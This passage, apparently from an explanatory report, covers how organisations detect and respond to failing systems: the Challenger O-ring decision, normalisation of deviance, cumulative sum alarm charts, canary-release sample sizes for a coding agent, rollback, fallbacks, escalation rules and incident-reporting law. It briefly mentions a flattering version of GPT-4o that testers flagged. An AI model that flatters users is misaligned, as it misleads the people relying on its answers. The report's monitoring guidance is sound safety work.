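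*Synthetic Priors* (2026) fitted a curve relating temperature to damage on 23 of these flights. It estimated an 87% chance of damage to at least one ring at 31°F, with a range of 62% to 99%. Damage does not always destroy a shuttle. The 1989 paper estimated that the chance of a catastrophic joint failure was at least 13% at 31°F and about 2% at 60°F. Both 31°F estimates extend a curve more than 20 degrees below the coldest flight, so the exact figures deserve little trust.

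Robison, Hoeker and Young (2002), writing with Roger Boisjoly, one of the Thiokol engineers, dispute that a better chart would have saved the crew. The engineers did not have the temperatures for every flight, and had asked for more data but not received it. But they didn't need the chart to justify a delay, because the boosters were certified only down to 40°F and had never flown below 53°F.

The more serious mistake was reversing the burden of proof. Normally, Thiokol had to show that its rockets were ready. That evening, Lund testified, his team tried to show that they weren't, and "couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work." There was too little data from cold launches for anyone to prove it.

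### How people get used to a warning

NASA had years of earlier warnings. The designers had expected no hot gas to reach the O-rings at all. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, inspectors found that gas had eroded one ring by 0.053 inches. NASA and Thiokol responded to this and later damage by raising the amount of damage they considered acceptable. At one point they predicted that erosion would reach 0.090 inches at worst, and justified flying on the grounds that a ring could still seal with 0.095 inches missing, a margin of about 5%.

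In July 1985 NASA made the problem a formal constraint on launching, but the manager of the booster project waived it for six flights in a row. That summer, Boisjoly warned Thiokol's managers in writing of "a catastrophe of the highest order", as *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) recounts. Five days before the launch, NASA's tracking system listed the problem as closed, which the project manager later called an error. The senior managers responsible for the launch did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

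The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. People depart from a standard, nothing bad happens, and the departure becomes the new standard, from which they depart again. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* notes that Vaughan had expected to find malpractice but found a subtler explanation. Each decision looked reasonable to people who compared it with the previous one, and few compared it with the original design.

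The same thing happened before NASA lost the shuttle *Columbia* in 2003. Insulating foam had broken off the fuel tank on at least 30 earlier missions, and NASA had downgraded the problem only months before a piece of foam fatally damaged the wing. *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023) describes a study of anomaly reports in the shuttle programme. The number of reports fell before each disaster, probably because staff had stopped regarding familiar problems as anomalies, so a fall in reported problems can be a bad sign.

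Vaughan's account explains why people tolerate a known problem, and *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) adds why they keep moving closer to danger. In Rasmussen's model, work has to stay within three limits: costs the company can survive, a workload staff can manage, and enough care to prevent accidents. Managers push for lower costs and staff look for easier methods, so work moves away from the first two limits and towards the third.

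People usually notice when costs or workloads are too high. They may not notice the safety limit, especially in a system with several layers of protection, because removing one layer has no visible effect while the others still work. One department's shortcut can be safe or unsafe depending on shortcuts in other departments that it doesn't know about. Rasmussen therefore expects such protections to decay under pressure to save money. He also warns that people tend to use up any extra safety margin, so he prefers to make the limit visible and let staff practise working near it.

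### Do these accounts only explain the past?

Reiman and Rollenhagen point out that major accidents prove safety theories wrong only until somebody explains the accident, in hindsight, with an existing theory. Normalisation of deviance can be fitted to accidents in this way, because every large organisation tolerates some departures from its rules, whether or not it has an accident.

The evidence doesn't remove this doubt. Of the 33 studies that Sedlar and colleagues reviewed, 21 relied on secondary data and seven were case studies. According to several of the studies, nobody has measured whether acting on these ideas reduces risk. To test them fairly, researchers would list the departures that many sites tolerate today, predict which sites will have accidents, and check the predictions years later.

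Still, even without hindsight, anyone with access to NASA's records in December 1985 could have counted the waivers and seen that the permitted damage had grown. These facts did not prove that a shuttle would be lost, but they were a good reason for someone outside the booster project to take another look. An organisation can make such a review mandatory in advance, for example after a third waiver of the same limit.

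### An alarm level chosen in advance

Staff can also decide beforehand how much bad news will count as an alarm. A cumulative sum chart does this for a regular count, such as wrong answers per hour. It keeps a running total of how far the counts exceed a reference value, and never lets the total fall below zero:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + latest count − reference value).

Suppose a system normally makes 10 errors per interval, and its operators want to know if the number rises to 15. They set the reference value halfway between, at 12.5, and sound the alarm when the total reaches 10. In normal use, the average interval subtracts 2.5, so the total stays near zero. After the rise, the average interval adds 2.5, and the alarm comes after about 10 ÷ 2.5 = 4 intervals. With realistic, uneven counts it might go like this:

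| Interval | Errors | Errors − 12.5 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 9 | −3.5 | 0 |
| 3 (rate has risen) | 16 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 14 | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 15 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 6 | 17 | 4.5 | 12.0 (alarm) |

None of these counts is alarming alone, because random errors that average ten per interval will occasionally reach 17. A simpler rule that sounds an alarm at any single count of 20 or more would give a false alarm about once in 290 intervals and take about eight intervals, on average, to detect the rise to 15. The chart gives about as few false alarms and detects the rise in little more than half the time.

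Because the total can't fall below zero, a thousand good intervals don't offset the next bad ones, whereas they would in an average over the system's whole history.

The alarm level sets the balance between delay and false alarms. These are approximate figures for errors that occur independently of one another:

| Alarm level | Intervals until the alarm at 15 errors each | Average intervals between false alarms |
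|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | about 40 |
| 10 | 4 | about 350 |
| 20 | 8 | over 25,000 |

Doubling the level from 10 to 20 doubles the delay but makes false alarms about 70 times rarer. With hourly counts, a level of 10 produces a false alarm about every two weeks, which an engineer can tolerate. A hospital that runs 100 such charts would get about seven a day and would need a higher level. The same chart can track the input drift tests in the previous section.

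People learn to ignore alarms that sound too often. Doctors in Bern complained that BEACON, the intensive care warning system, kept sounding just after patients arrived. Noori and colleagues found that 16.5% of its alarms came in the first hour after admission, and that these were about as common for patients who stayed stable as for those who later deteriorated. Doctors were already at the bedside then, so the hospital stopped sending them alarms from the first hour. It could justify the change because it had a record of every alarm. Without that record, staff might have learned to ignore BEACON at any hour.

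### How many users does a canary release need?

An alarm in live use comes after some users have encountered the problem, and a canary release limits how many do. The operator gives the new version to a small share of users, keeps the rest on the old one, and compares the two groups over the same period. Because both groups experience the same weather, news and workload, a difference between them probably comes from the new version.

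Small groups miss small losses. Suppose the old version of a coding agent completes 70% of its tasks and the new one 67%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the fall, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if the versions are equally good, each group needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.67 × 0.33) ÷ 0.03² ≈ 3,750 tasks.

The first bracket reflects the two chosen risks, the second reflects how much results vary by chance, and 0.03 is the difference to be detected. Detecting a fall to 60% would take about 350 tasks per group, while detecting a fall to 69% would take about 33,000. A service that handles 50,000 tasks a day and puts 1% of them in each group would need more than a week to detect the 3-point loss. If it compares the new version with everyone still on the old version, the canary group can be about half as large.

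Two habits make these numbers too optimistic. Staff often check the results every day and stop as soon as the difference seems significant. Ten evenly spaced checks raise the risk of a false alarm from 5% to about 19%, so each check needs a stricter threshold. Staff also tend to treat tasks from the same person as independent, although a fault may affect all of one person's tasks and none of another's.

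Even a large canary can miss a fault that affects few requests. If a fault ruined 0.8% of requests, the share that Anthropic's routing error affected at first, the success rate would fall from 70% to 69.4%, and detecting that drop would require more than 100,000 tasks in each group. Counting an unusual symptom separately, such as Thai characters in English answers, would reveal some faults much sooner than tracking the overall success rate.

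A canary also can't reveal a problem that appears only when everybody has the new version, or only in winter. It measures only what its designers chose to measure, which is why OpenAI's testers were a better guide to the flattering version of GPT-4o than its user comparisons were. A release rule should specify in advance what to do when the numbers look good but an experienced tester is uneasy. Delaying the release for a few more days of testing usually does little harm.

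### Rollback and a fallback for the whole fleet

If a release goes badly, the quickest remedy is usually to roll back to the previous version. This works only if the operator has kept everything that affected that version's behaviour, including its instructions, settings and data formats as well as the model. *Adapt or Drift* (QCon San Francisco, 2026), the outline of a talk that applies Rasmussen's model to AI services, recommends keeping versions of prompts and policies. Operators should also rehearse the rollback, because the new version may have changed stored data in ways the old one can't read.

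A rollback doesn't help if the world has changed, as it had at Clalit. The operator then needs a fallback, a simpler way of working that is safe to use until somebody finds the cause. The talk outline lists two common tools: a circuit breaker, which automatically stops sending requests to a failing component, and a fallback model, which answers in its place.

The fallback has to work when every user needs it at once, because a shared fault or a power cut affects them all. Suppose a fleet has 800 cars and a remote worker needs three minutes to help one. If 10 cars an hour need help, one worker is busy for half of each hour. If all 800 need help within the same hour, the company must have 40 workers available. An earlier warning, like Waymo's new alert, doesn't supply those workers. A safer design lets each car leave the junction and park without help.

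Software has the same problem. A fallback model with only enough servers for 5% of the traffic will collapse if all the traffic is suddenly sent to it. A hospital that switches off a sepsis alert needs nurses who still know how to screen patients by hand. The only convincing check is to switch off the main system in a drill at a busy time and see whether the fallback can handle the work.

### Who may stop the system?

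Somebody must have the authority to use these tools. Naveed and colleagues found that software now does much of the detecting and reporting of problems in machine learning systems, while people still do much of the investigating and responding. They conclude that monitoring works only if an organisation assigns clear responsibilities and has a procedure for passing problems upwards.

Nobody who opposed the Challenger launch had the power to stop it. The manager who could waive the obstacle to launching was also responsible for the boosters. The evening before the launch, another manager decided not to tell the people in charge of it about the engineers' objection.

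A written rule can settle these questions while nobody is under pressure. For the chart above, it might run as follows:

1. When the total reaches 10, the engineer on duty returns to the previous version within 15 minutes, without asking permission.
2. If the errors continue, the same engineer switches to the fallback and calls a named manager.
3. Only a second person, who is not responsible for the release date, may restart the new version, and only after seeing evidence that the fault is gone.
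4. Any exception has an end date, and a copy goes to someone outside the team.

The third step requires those who want to proceed to show that it is safe, a burden of proof that Thiokol dropped. The rule will sometimes stop a healthy system, so it suits services that can pause without much harm. An aircraft in flight can't stop, and switching off a medical alarm can lead to deaths. In such cases the rule should name the safest alternative. No controlled study shows that this set of rules prevents accidents. We recommend it because each step would have interrupted a failure that did happen.

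### What does the law require?

Medical device manufacturers have the most developed monitoring duties. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, they must keep collecting data on devices in use and report serious incidents, in most cases within 15 days. They must also report any statistically significant increase in certain less serious incidents, and set out in advance how they will identify one. A cumulative sum chart can detect such an increase. The EU's AI Act adds monitoring duties for high-risk AI in medical devices, but these will not apply before August 2027.

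In the United States, manufacturers must generally report deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration within 30 days of learning about them. This rule may not cover a gradual loss of accuracy that nobody has connected with an injury. Such a connection is easy to miss because, as Noori and colleagues point out, no standard for recording each use of AI in medical care is widely used. They propose one, MedLog, which stores the model's version, inputs and answer and, where possible, what happened to the patient.

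American carmakers, including makers of driverless cars, must notify NHTSA within five working days of deciding that a vehicle has a safety defect. Since 1 July 2026, California has gone further by giving people outside the company a limited power to stop the system. Under AB 1777, police can issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, and emergency officials can order a company to direct its cars away from an area within two minutes.

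The EU has required developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models to track and report serious incidents since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce this since August 2026. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California defines such incidents mainly in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk, so a developer would probably not have had to report a flattering chatbot or a coding agent that lost its earlier reasoning.
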